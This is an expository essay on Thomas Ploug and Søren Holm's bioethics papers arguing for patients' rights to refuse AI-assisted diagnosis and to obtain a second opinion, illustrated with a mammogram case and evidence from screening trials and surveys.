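# Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm on patients' rights to refuse AI diagnosis and to obtain a second opinion

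## The two papers, their authors and the ideas they rely on

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm are Danish bioethicists who argue that patients need specific rights when physicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to diagnose them. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2019), they claim that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. The journal *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* published this paper online in July 2019 and in print in its first issue of 2020. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, published in *Bioethics* in 2023, they claim that patients should have a right to a second opinion when AI has helped to diagnose them or plan their treatment, and that another AI system might be able to provide it.

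The right to refuse lets a patient keep AI out of her diagnosis, while the right to a second opinion lets her have an AI diagnosis checked. Ploug and Holm propose the second-opinion right partly to protect what they think regulation by risk category leaves unprotected. Their example of such regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote.

Ploug is a philosopher and a professor at Aalborg University, which lists him as director of its Centre for AI Ethics, Law, and Policy. Holm trained as a physician and a philosopher. He is professor of bioethics at the University of Manchester, has held a part-time chair in medical ethics at the University of Oslo since 1999, and edited the *Journal of Medical Ethics* from 2004 to 2011. Both have sat on Denmark's national ethics council. Søren Holm is easy to confuse with Sune Hannibal Holm, a University of Copenhagen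 philosopher who works on algorithmic fairness and wrote *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) but had no part in either paper.

In his 2024 lecture *AI in medicine*, Holm lists these two rights alongside a right to know that AI has played a part in one's care, and how it did so, and a right to contest the outcome effectively.

### What an AI diagnostic system does

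An AI diagnostic system is software that proposes a diagnosis from data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a set of blood values or a medical record. Developers train most current systems on thousands of past cases, adjusting the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the known answers well enough. For a new patient, the model typically produces a set of probabilities. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) imagine a system that reports a 77% chance of one condition, a 10% chance of another and a 13% chance of something it cannot classify. Once the developers switch off the learning and "lock" the model, the same input always produces the same output.

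Suppose a woman without symptoms has a routine mammogram, a breast X-ray. The clinic uses AI to read the image and writes to tell her that it shows no sign of cancer.

That letter could come from either of two arrangements. In one, the system advises a radiologist, who looks at the image and the system's assessment and then decides. In the other, the system decides alone, and if it classifies an image as clear, the letter goes out without anyone looking at the image. Holm confines his 2024 lecture to advisory systems. The 2023 paper covers both, because Ploug and Holm expect some systems to outperform physicians, and insisting on a physician's own diagnosis could then give patients less accurate results. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), a legal analysis of European data protection law, adds a middle category of partly automated decisions and mentions heart patient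 monitoring as a field where automation goes beyond assistance.

Ploug and Holm describe a widespread view that AI should only advise. A strict version of this view is demanding because the physician must be able to say, without appealing to the system's answer, why the diagnosis is the best explanation of the patient's signs and symptoms. A radiologist who agrees with the system nearly every time, under pressure to get through the day's images, may be making the decisions only formally. A patient who is told that "a doctor made the decision" may therefore not know how much the doctor relied on the system. In *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, an article on breast cancer screening, Jensen and Bjerring (2026) report the criticism that a merely subordinate role for AI is too abstract an idea and hard to put into practice.

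### Opacity

Opacity means that nobody can fully spell out a system's route from data to diagnosis or follow it step by step. A locked model can be opaque even though it is fully determinate, not random. In principle, an engineer could print out every weight and intermediate value that led to the word "clear". Ploug and Holm point out that such a printout would be a complete explanation but, except in very simple cases, a useless one. There are too many numbers, and many of them correspond to nothing a human would recognise. For example, a system might respond to a texture of pixels in one corner of an X-ray that radiology has no name for.

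Researchers in "explainable AI" try to get around this with simplified accounts of what a model does. For medical images, the usual tool is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the classification. A heat map of the woman's mammogram could show where the evidence lay, but not which feature in that region mattered or why the system took it to be harmless. A radiologist, if asked, could explain that she saw a shadow, considered a tumour, and thought a cyst more likely because the shadow had a smooth edge.

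How much this difference matters depends on why one wants an explanation. A record of the system's results on many thousands of past mammograms is enough to show whether it is usually right, even if no one knows how it works inside, but not whether it is right about this particular patient.

### Bias, automation bias and deskilling

Ploug and Holm use "bias" to mean systematic error that leads to morally unjustified differences in how groups of patients are treated. Errors that affect everyone at random are bad, but they are not bias. A justified difference between groups is not bias either, as when a system flags older women more often because breast cancer becomes more common with age.

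Their example is an algorithm that US health care providers used widely to choose high-risk patients for a care-management programme, which gave them extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that correcting the algorithm's racial bias would raise the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Claus Bossen and his co-editors explain the cause of the bias in *Kunstig Intelligens og sundhed* (2026), an issue of the Danish journal Tidsskrift for Forskning i Sygdom og Samfund on AI and health. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a proxy for illness. Because Black Americans have poorer access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

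The figures are seven years old and concern one algorithm that allocated help and did not diagnose patients, so they are not an estimate of how biased diagnostic systems are today. The case still shows that bias can come from the choice of what to predict. A system could predict costs very well and still be badly biased, and more accurate data on spending would not have fixed the problem.

The problem can also come from the training examples. Bossen and his co-editors cite research on collections of skin-lesion images, which were so unbalanced in ethnicity, skin tone and geographical origin that systems trained on them may be much less accurate for some groups. The same could happen with mammograms. If the woman belongs to a group that was rare among the training images, her "clear" result may be less reliable than her neighbour's, and she could not tell this from the letter.

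Automation bias has a similar name but is a fault in people, the tendency of clinicians to rely too much on a system's advice in place of their own judgement. According to the studies that Ploug and Holm cite, the factors that drive it include time pressure, the physician's self-confidence, trust in the system and the complexity of the task. In the mammogram case, the radiologist sees that the system has found nothing and looks a little less carefully. If the system has missed a tumour, the radiologist is then more likely to miss it too.

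Deskilling happens more slowly, as clinicians lose skills they no longer use because a system does the work. The evidence in the 2023 paper is indirect. It comes from a study of American-style primary care in which physicians who had begun to use electronic medical records reported less clinical knowledge, more stereotyping of patients and less confidence in their decisions.

The study examined software that stored and organised notes, and it relied on physicians' own reports, so it makes deskilling by AI plausible but does not measure it. In his lecture, Holm concludes that both effects make the professional's contribution to any shared decision less reliable. This matters for every proposal to protect patients by keeping a human involved.

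### Informed consent, and two kinds of right

Medicine already has a standard way to protect a patient's choices, which is informed consent. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme, Vayena and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an "autonomous, generally written authorization" by which a patient permits a doctor to perform a medical act. The patient must receive full and understandable information about the nature and risks of the procedure, and must decide without undue interference.

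*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (2022) describes a split between American jurisdictions over how much physicians must tell patients. Some require physicians to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose in the circumstances, while others require them to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant and want to hear about. The test could determine whether the clinic has to mention AI to the woman at all. Radiologists who regard the system as one more piece of equipment might see no reason to bring it up, but many patients would want to know. In 2020, Amann and colleagues found no ethical consensus on whether consent requires physicians to disclose their use of an opaque system.

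Consent is also limited in scope. The woman agreed to a mammogram and could have declined it, but this doesn't settle whether she may choose how the clinic reads the image. Philosophers distinguish negative rights, which require others not to interfere, from positive rights, which require someone to provide something. She has a negative right to a second opinion if the clinic may not stop her from taking her images to another radiologist at her own expense. Ploug and Holm defend a positive right, which would require the health service to arrange the second opinion for her.

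The right to refuse treatment is mostly a negative right: nobody may operate on an unwilling patient who is competent to decide. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), a study of AI in a British clinical pathway, notes that patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that it is less clear whether they may refuse to let AI analyse slides of samples already taken from them. Medical professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples and which tests to run. A right to refuse AI diagnosis also has a positive component, which places a burden on somebody else, because a patient who turns down the AI reading presumably still wants a reading, and a radiologist has to do it. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (2026) states that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative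 exists.

### What the woman with the clear mammogram might want

Suppose a patient learns that AI helped read her mammogram. She might want a reading by humans only, perhaps because she distrusts the system, or because she objects to the place AI is taking in health care and would do so even if the system were excellent. The right to refuse that Ploug and Holm propose would entitle her to have physicians carry out the diagnosis and treatment planning themselves, but not to a clinic free of all equipment that contains AI.

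She might be content with the AI reading but also want another. Ploug and Holm use "second opinion" to mean an independent assessment, made without influence from whoever gave the first. A radiologist who had already seen the word "clear" on the screen could not provide one. This right also suits her situation poorly, since patients typically seek second opinions when much is at stake and they have some reason for doubt. Much is at stake for her, but a reassuring letter gives her little reason for doubt, and if the system has missed a tumour she may find out only when symptoms appear.

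Or she might want an explanation. Ploug and Holm distinguish three kinds of puzzlement behind such requests, and each calls for a different answer. If she wonders how certain the result is, she needs to know how accurate the system is and why the radiologist relied on it. If the result surprises her, say because she felt a lump after the appointment, she needs to hear why the evidence counts against cancer. If she suspects that something is wrong with the process, for instance that nobody tested the system on women like her, a heat map will not help much. She may then need contestability, meaning the ability to challenge the decision and the information to do so.

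Finally, the patient might want an AI diagnosis when her clinic does not use AI, or when a radiologist has overruled a system with a better record than his own. In the 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm sketch a right to be offered one in such cases, even if no physician can explain the diagnosis.

Patients in the focus groups behind *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021) voiced several of these wishes. They wanted to choose AI or opt out of it, to dispute or correct its recommendations, and to examine the reasons for them. Focus groups cannot measure how common such wishes are, and people who want a choice in principle may seldom use it when they receive good news.

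## The right to refuse AI diagnosis

### What a patient may refuse

Ploug and Holm propose a right to have physicians alone diagnose and plan treatment. It applies both to older AI programs that follow hand-written rules and to systems that learn from data. Their 2020 paper leaves out AI that delivers treatment, such as a surgical robot.

Ploug and Holm spelled out the exception for equipment that contains AI in 2023. Under it, the woman with the mammogram cannot demand an older X-ray machine if the clinic's machine uses AI to sharpen the image. She can refuse a system that marks a suspicious region or estimates the probability of cancer. Other uses, such as software that moves worrying images to the top of the radiologist's queue, are harder to classify. This software gives nobody a diagnosis, but it has to estimate which images show cancer in order to sort them.

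A further question is how much AI involvement triggers the right. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, distinguishes a weak version, which lets patients refuse a diagnosis made entirely by a machine, from a strong version, which lets them refuse one in which a machine took part. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is closer to the weak version. Ploug and Holm need the strong version because most systems on the market advise clinicians, and the weak version would not help a woman whose radiologist consulted such a system and then signed off on the diagnosis.

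Ploug has since endorsed a longer list of patient rights, reported in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. The list includes a right to give or withdraw consent to AI diagnosis, and a much narrower right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without the patient's consent. One example would be a program that looks for signs of depression in people's social media posts.

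### The physician's part in a patient's choices

One of the three grounds in the 2020 paper for a right to refuse AI diagnosis is that physicians help patients to form their preferences and values and to act on them. In outline, the argument is that many medical decisions depend on what the patient cares about as well as on the facts, and that patients often work out what they care about in conversation with a physician, whose place an AI system cannot take. On this view, a patient loses something if AI takes over her diagnosis and treatment planning, so she should be free to decline.

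Ploug and Holm describe the physician's role more fully in their 2023 paper. She has to explain a diagnosis in a way that helps the patient protect himself and pursue his wider interests, which means judging how much he can take in, what he wants to know and where he is vulnerable. They call this a moral act, and they expect AI systems to outperform physicians at diagnosis long before those systems can perform it.

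Holm adds that AI advice usually rests on a fixed, unstated ranking of interests. Hatherley gives two examples. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, prioritized length of life over quality of life, although some patients would choose the reverse. A mammogram system flags images that score above a threshold. A woman who fears a missed cancer would want a lower threshold than a woman who fears an unnecessary biopsy, but the system applies the same one to both.

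Hatherley does not think this threatens patients' autonomy. A medical textbook can favour one goal over another just as a program can, and physicians have their own thresholds for making a diagnosis. If the clinician knows which values the system favours and discusses the options with the patient, little harm is done.

This is a good reply for advisory systems. The argument from values shows that patients need a physician, but not that the physician must work without AI. The argument is stronger when the physician simply passes on a result she doesn't understand. Gerdes (2025) describes this as a kind of double paternalism, in which the physician follows the system and the patient follows the physician. The argument doesn't fit the mammogram case well, because a woman who gets her result by letter doesn't talk to a physician whether or not the clinic uses AI.

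### Bias and opacity

The second ground combines bias with opacity. A patient should be able to refuse a system that may treat some groups of patients unjustly if nobody can check whether it has done so in her case.

Radiologists can be biased too, and nobody can inspect their reasoning completely either. The 2020 paper's answer, as Hatherley summarises it, is that medicine already has restraints on human bias that algorithms do not face: teamwork, informed consent, training in ethics and law, malpractice suits and the fear of a bad reputation.

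Hatherley doubts that these restraints work well, given how much bias persists in health care. He also thinks several of them apply to AI. An advisory system always works alongside a clinician, and developers can be sued and disgraced, as happened to the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. He also cites algorithmic aversion, the tendency of people, especially experts, to prefer their own judgement to a program's. If physicians tend to discount a system's advice, its biases may do less damage than their own.

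Automation bias has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect either tendency to prevail everywhere. A confident specialist may dismiss a system that a tired colleague follows. The point about lawsuits is also weaker than it looks, because a patient can sue over bias only if someone has detected it, and detecting it may require statistics on thousands of patients.

This ground is strongest for patients whom the training data represented poorly. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) argues that for such patients, refusal may be a rational response to missing evidence. The paper discusses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but the point also applies to imaging. By the same reasoning, if good studies showed that a system was accurate for women like her, and fairer than the local radiologists, concern about bias would be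 a reason to accept it.

### Concern about what AI will do to society

The third ground does not depend on how well the system performs. A woman might believe that the system reads mammograms better than any radiologist and still refuse it because she fears where health care is heading.

According to Hatherley, Ploug and Holm count a concern about the future as rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and if her explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Their examples are that AI may outmatch physicians, that diagnosis may become a monopoly, and that AI systems may take control of key institutions. They offer five separate arguments for a right to act on rational concerns about the future, and the right to refuse AI diagnosis is meant to follow from that right.

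Patients do have worries of this kind. Participants in the focus groups behind *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* were generally open to AI, but staff cuts and the replacement of radiologists were among their main reasons for rejecting it. They also expected growing commercialisation to harm patient care.

By 2023 Ploug and Holm had made this the main justification. They now describe the right to refuse as "a protection of the citizen as a political actor", whereas informed consent has its roots in medical ethics. The patient's concerns must meet conditions of rationality and public reason. The 2020 paper cites John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, two philosophers associated with public reason. Roughly, the idea is that citizens who disagree about religion and the good life should defend their political demands with reasons that others could accept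 without sharing their faith or philosophy. A woman could meet this condition by saying she fears that one company will come to control cancer screening, but not by saying that her religion forbids machines to judge human bodies.

The Spanish legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain replied to the original paper in 2020. He accepts the right but thinks it cannot rest on rational concerns unless we are willing to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He would base it on social pluralism or individual autonomy instead.

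It is hard to see how a clinic could run such a test. Medicine already lets a competent Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion without asking whether the belief behind the refusal is rational, and it would be strange to demand better reasons from someone who only wants a radiologist to read her X-ray. Ploug and Holm could answer that public reason explains why a legislature should create the right, and that any patient may then use it for any reason. That view would be more workable, but it isn't quite what they wrote. They protect people's societal concerns "in so far as these concerns satisfy conditions of rationality and public reason", which ties the protection to the individual's own concerns.

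Hatherley objects that the third ground would justify too many rights of refusal. People have also had rational concerns about managed care, the system in which American health insurers control costs by steering patients' choice of doctors and treatments. If rational concern about a practice gave patients a right to refuse it, they would have a right to refuse managed care, which Hatherley thinks they plainly lack. Requiring public reasons does not answer the objection, since the usual complaints about managed care are public reasons.

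The best reply is probably to accept a weaker principle. Rational concern gives a patient some claim to an alternative, but the extent of that claim depends on how much meeting it would burden others. No hospital can exempt one patient from the way a country finances its health care, but a clinic may well be able to have a radiologist read one mammogram without AI. On this view, the third ground cannot establish the right without an account of the burden on others.

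Not everyone who has this concern wants a right to refuse AI diagnosis. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, interviewed stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals in Germany and Switzerland. One survivor feared that automation to save staff costs would leave patients lying in sterile rooms, seeing a human being once a day if they were lucky. But he also thought that doctors must be free to choose their methods and that patients should have no say.

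### Liberty and the human alternative

In his 2024 lecture, Holm gives another defense of the human option, based on a distinction between "liberty", the set of options available to a person, and "autonomy", the freedom to choose among them. A clinic that reads every mammogram with AI might respect each woman's decision about whether to attend and still deny her the option of having only a human read it. Holm concludes that a system without "human only" care restricts liberty and leaves patients less room to act as citizens.

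Every health service restricts liberty in this broad sense, because none can offer everything. Holm notes that philosophers disagree about which kinds of unavailability count as restrictions. His argument gives a health service a reason to keep human-only care but does not establish how much it should spend on it.

Temsah and colleagues would separate two claims in the patient's request. Asking to keep AI away from her data and her care is a negative claim, which may carry substantial weight, particularly where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake. Asking the institution to run a parallel service without AI is a positive claim on its staff, time and infrastructure, which is harder to justify. They think patients have strong claims over what is done to their bodies and information but less clear claims over the tools clinicians use to think. The woman with the mammogram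 is making both the negative and the positive claim, because she still wants it read.

De Miguel Beriain would limit the right where honouring it would cost too much, deprive other patients of adequate care, or make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment.

The limit on harm should rarely stop a woman from refusing to have AI read her mammogram. A radiologist's reading is not futile, and a woman who is allowed to skip screening altogether can surely accept the smaller risk of a less accurate reading. This would change only if radiologists working without AI became so much less accurate than AI that a responsible radiologist would refuse to work that way.

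Cost and fairness to others depend on how many women refuse. Suppose a clinic reads 20,000 mammograms a year. If one woman in a hundred refuses AI, radiologists have 200 mammograms to read without it, which is inconvenient but manageable. If three in ten refuse, they have 6,000, and women who were happy with AI may wait longer for their results.

Honouring the right also requires clinicians who can read a mammogram without AI, however few patients refuse. Pathologists in the workshops that informed *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* wondered how juniors would learn if AI handled the straightforward cases. A health service that wanted to honour the right in twenty years would have to keep training people now to diagnose without AI.

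The idea is foreign to some health systems. One participant in the same workshops said that the National Health Service "is not designed for choice", and that a focus on choice might be unethical when resources are so short. Others thought it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no alternative. English common law gives patients no right to demand a treatment or to decide how a laboratory processes their samples.

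Linghua Yu holds that refusal means little without a clinically reasonable alternative, and in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* lists other situations in which the right may fail. In a life-threatening emergency, a long discussion of AI could delay treatment. Patients who are unconscious, confused or very young need someone to decide for them, and an adolescent may welcome AI that her parents reject. Routine breast screening normally avoids these problems because it is not urgent and the patient is a competent adult, so the mammogram is about as favourable a case for the right as one could find.

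In a British pilot survey reported in Smith and Ives's *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), 27 of 42 respondents considered it essential or important that patients with capacity can reject AI, while 40 said the same about withdrawing systems suspected of causing harm that nobody could mitigate. One respondent compared people who refuse AI to those who oppose vaccines and might make their own care worse. Another asked, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" The respondents were mostly patients and health professionals who had volunteered, so the survey is a better guide to the range of opinions than to how common each one is.

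Ploug and Holm came to see refusal as a weaker protection than a second opinion, partly because a patient who refuses AI also gives up its benefits.

### Whether the clinic has to tell her

A patient cannot refuse an AI system she doesn't know about. Holm therefore includes the right to know about AI in the minimum that patients need. Hatherley denies that clinicians have any duty to disclose their use of advisory systems whose learning has been switched off.

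Hatherley borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen. A physician's judgement also reflects half-remembered lectures, recent journal articles and the last thirty patients she saw, and nobody expects her to disclose those. Patients' preferences cannot settle what she must disclose either. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds if they learned their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. Hatherley also fears that disclosure could do harm. If a system is unsafe, the clinic should not use it, and warning the patient may only help the clinic and the developer escape responsibility.

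This last point is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for testing, but a weak reason for not telling patients about a system that has passed its tests. The comparison with lectures and articles is also imperfect, since neither involves assessing this particular woman's X-ray. Temsah and colleagues find a closer parallel in trainees who take part in an operation, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing who is involved. They want clinicians to explain what the AI does, whether patient data leave the institution and how much a human reviews the output.

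Hatherley's case against disclosure also depends partly on his case against the right to refuse. He rejects the argument that patients need to know about the AI in order to refuse it, because he finds the right too broad and too demanding. But if the right held only where a clinic could reasonably provide a human reading, those clinics would have to tell patients about the AI, or only patients who happened to ask would have the option. Other clinics would need a different reason to disclose, such as the patient's interest in contesting a result or going elsewhere.

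People asked about disclosure disagree in much the same way. Some of Amann and colleagues' interviewees compared it to a warning about side effects, while others thought it could confuse patients or erode their trust, especially in an emergency. In the British survey, 32 of 42 respondents thought it essential or important that patients know when clinicians use AI, but one pointed out that patients aren't told about every other tool clinicians use.

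Telling patients need not take long. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a one-sentence notice, a plain-language label that takes half a minute to read, and a fuller explanation for those who want it. It also proposes letting patients choose a human-only review without penalty. For breast screening, the clinic would have to put the notice in the invitation, because the system has already read the image by the time the results letter arrives.

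## The right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis

### The argument and the harm it starts from

Ploug and Holm build their 2023 argument on five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients, because some of its decisions will be inaccurate or biased.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect patients from this harm less effectively than a second opinion would.
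4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of the harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

They conclude that patients should have a right to a second opinion when clinicians use AI.

The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a right to protect oneself could be merely negative, whereas the right in the conclusion is positive. Ploug and Holm admit this gap and reply that the case for informed consent has the same one. A right to autonomy doesn't by itself oblige a surgeon to explain the options, but medicine accepts informed consent as a good way to protect patients' rights. The case for a right to a second opinion therefore depends on how well second opinions work and what they cost.

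The second premise is easier to defend. A perfectly accurate system would need to take every relevant factor into account, learn from a huge amount of accurate data, and receive complete data on each patient, which doesn't happen in ordinary clinics. Ploug and Holm add that even if perfect systems are coming, it would be wrong to regulate today's systems as though they were already perfect.

A large Swedish trial shows how much error remains in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8%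 without it. The rest were found before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

The trial measured radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. Screening with AI still missed roughly one cancer in five, which supports the premise. But screening without AI missed one in four, even though two radiologists checked every woman in that group. If the risk of a missed cancer gives patients a claim to a second opinion, patients whose doctors work without AI have at least as strong a claim. Ploug and Holm therefore need to explain why the right should be specific to AI.

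### Why consent and refusal protect patients less well

Ploug and Holm see three weaknesses in consent and refusal. The first is that these rights let a patient avoid the consequences of an error without correcting it. A second opinion has a real advantage here, but a smaller one than they suggest. It can correct the patient's diagnosis, but the system will go on misreading similar images unless someone reports the mistake and the developer fixes it.

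Patients who refuse AI also give up its benefits. If the Swedish figures held at her clinic, a woman with cancer who refused AI would lower the chance that screening found the cancer from about 80% to 74%. With a second opinion, she could keep the AI reading and have somebody check it.

Ploug and Holm expect patients to give up these protections as AI improves. They cite their earlier work on how consent becomes a habit, partly because people have to consent to get what they want. Patients don't have to forgo what they want to get a second opinion, so they may be less tempted to give up that right. Ploug and Holm leave that question to empirical research.

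Refusal also works for a patient who suspects nothing, an advantage that Ploug and Holm don't discuss. The woman with the reassuring letter would probably never request a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, distinguish second opinions that patients request, those that physicians request, and those that a rule requires in every case, as in German breast screening. A required second reading would catch more missed cancers than a right to request one.

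### Why AI might be a special case

Ploug and Holm single out AI partly because of concerns about explanation. A physician can give reasons for a diagnosis, and even "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours, and they all had X" counts as one. She can also fit the explanation to the patient, which is a moral act.

Ploug and Holm drew a less sharp contrast between physicians and AI in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020). They wrote that health professionals are arguably black boxes too, that nobody can fully replicate their reasoning, and that no relevant difference justifies a double standard. By 2023 they held that a physician can make all her premises explicit and that others can follow her reasoning step by step. Some clinicians would agree with the earlier paper. One quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024)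 said, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us."

The point about moral acts holds despite this objection, because a physician can explain a diagnosis considerately without knowing exactly how she reached it. Language models have narrowed the gap between AI and physicians, since a chatbot can rephrase a diagnosis for a frightened patient or an expert one, although the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. A patient who lacks a considerate explanation still needs a physician to talk to, and a second AI reading wouldn't give her that. This argument therefore supports a right to a physician's opinion better than it supports the right that Ploug and Holm propose.

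Their next reason is that AI makes physicians less able to check its diagnoses. Automation bias and deskilling can reinforce each other, since physicians who have lost skills rely on the system even more. Holm adds in his lecture that making systems explainable solves neither problem.

The evidence has improved since 2023 but is still thin. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of clinicians who use AI. Their accuracy fell sharply when the system gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. In one study of deskilling, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting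 the effects are.

Physicians can also rely on AI too little, as they apparently did in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In the Swedish trial, any automation bias didn't cancel out the benefit of AI. These results don't refute Ploug and Holm, since a system can help most patients and still mislead a radiologist in a particular case. But they do mean that physicians with AI are not generally worse than physicians without it, so automation bias is a reason to make the check independent rather than proof that patients whose physicians use AI are worse off.

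The last reason is that AI repeats its errors, so running a locked model again on the same data is pointless. A physician who reconsiders a case may change her mind, even though people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Ploug and Holm infer that a physician, unlike a locked model, can give a second opinion on her own diagnosis. However, the argument covers only identical data; if the woman has another mammogram, the same system might flag it.

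Many language models don't fit this description. They usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different diagnoses. Suppose a model gives the wrong diagnosis for a patient in nine out of ten runs. A second run will probably repeat the mistake, and the patient may take the agreement as confirmation. If the second run differs, she learns that the model gives varying diagnoses for her case, but she still doesn't know which one to believe.

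So the claim that AI always repeats its errors is false for these models, but it is enough that two runs share the same training and much of the same tendency to err. This weaker claim sets AI apart less, because a physician who looks twice also brings the same training and habits to both readings. It supports a rule that neither a physician nor an AI should count as an independent check on their own diagnosis.

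### A right to an AI diagnosis that no physician can explain

Ploug and Holm think patients should also have a right to be offered a fully automated diagnosis when it is likely to lead to a better outcome than one involving a human. It would complement the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions. They argue that health services exist to provide the best possible care and that the public expects this. Meeting this expectation protects autonomy as well as health, because people can plan their lives around a service they can rely on.

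Ploug and Holm then ask what a physician's explanation is for. If its main purpose is to protect patients from harm, a second opinion could provide much of that protection, which makes the two proposed rights depend on each other. A patient can more safely accept an unexplained diagnosis if she can have it checked, but a poor check weakens the case for offering her the diagnosis.

AI alone produces better results in some tasks but not in others. In breast screening, it seems about as good as radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) includes results from ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The European Society of Breast Imaging, in *ESR Essentials* (2025), reports that AI beat radiologists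 in reader studies but performed about the same when researchers compared it with past readings from real screening programmes.

A woman could not yet claim, based on these figures, that a fully automated reading would probably serve her better. GPT-4's 92% on written cases might better support such a claim, although someone had already gathered and written up the facts of each case.

In place of an explanation, Ploug and Holm would give patients four kinds of information. Their 2020 paper on contestability divides these into thirteen items:

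| Kind of information | What the patient could find out |
|---|---|
| Data | What types of personal data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | What data the developers trained it on, who labelled those data, and what biases anyone has tested it for |
| Performance | How accurate it is, how testers measured this, which findings mattered most to her result, what the alternatives were and how probable, and what would lead to a new assessment |
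| Division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible |

Ploug and Holm would require clinics to tell every patient that a professional used advice from an AI. Clinics would have to make the rest of this information available only if the patient contests the result. If she can make a plausible case for bias, she may also have it investigated in her own case, for instance by altering the input data to see whether the result changes.

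Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, compare this with taking a car to a mechanic. Most people just drop off the car and collect it later, but the mechanic should explain the repair if they ask. Holm and Ploug also reject the idea that an explanation succeeds when it creates trust, because a clinician could then succeed by mentioning a system's strengths and hiding its weaknesses.

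Most of the thirteen items would help a patient decide whether to seek a second opinion. For example, a woman has a reason to want one if nobody tested the system on women like her. But if the system is opaque, the clinic may have to leave one item, the key findings behind the patient's own result, partly blank. Ploug and Holm later acknowledged that most explanation methods show which factors generally influence a system's classifications, not why it classified a particular patient as it did.

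### Why a second AI has to be independent

The second opinion could come from a physician or from another AI system. A physician could explain her view, and patients may trust her more, but her time is expensive and deskilling could make an independent human opinion harder to find. Ploug and Holm expect competition among developers to make AI opinions affordable. An AI could also be fast enough to give second opinions in urgent cases, where they aren't currently feasible and where time pressure makes automation bias most likely. Ploug and Holm would ideally let patients choose between a physician and an AI, but they accept that evidence on performance and cost may eventually favour offering only the AI.

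An AI second opinion is useful only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first system misses 10 of 100 cancers, and we can choose among three other systems that also miss 10% of cancers. An exact copy of the first will miss the same 10 and flag none of them. A system that makes its mistakes independently of the first will, on average, miss one of those 10 and flag nine. A system that shares six of the first system's misses will flag four. All three have the same accuracy score, although they differ in how many of the first system's misses they catch.

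Ploug and Holm require the second model to be "substantially independent" but leave the definition of that term to future research. A model from a different company isn't necessarily independent, because both developers may have trained on the same public image collections, or on images labelled by radiologists who tend to miss the same things.

The available evidence suggests that related systems overlap considerably. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one commercial system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For cancers that emerged between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade therefore improved detection only of cancers that radiologists had already found.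 The two versions may not have flagged the same cancers, but a clinic shouldn't assume that a new version is an independent check on the old one.

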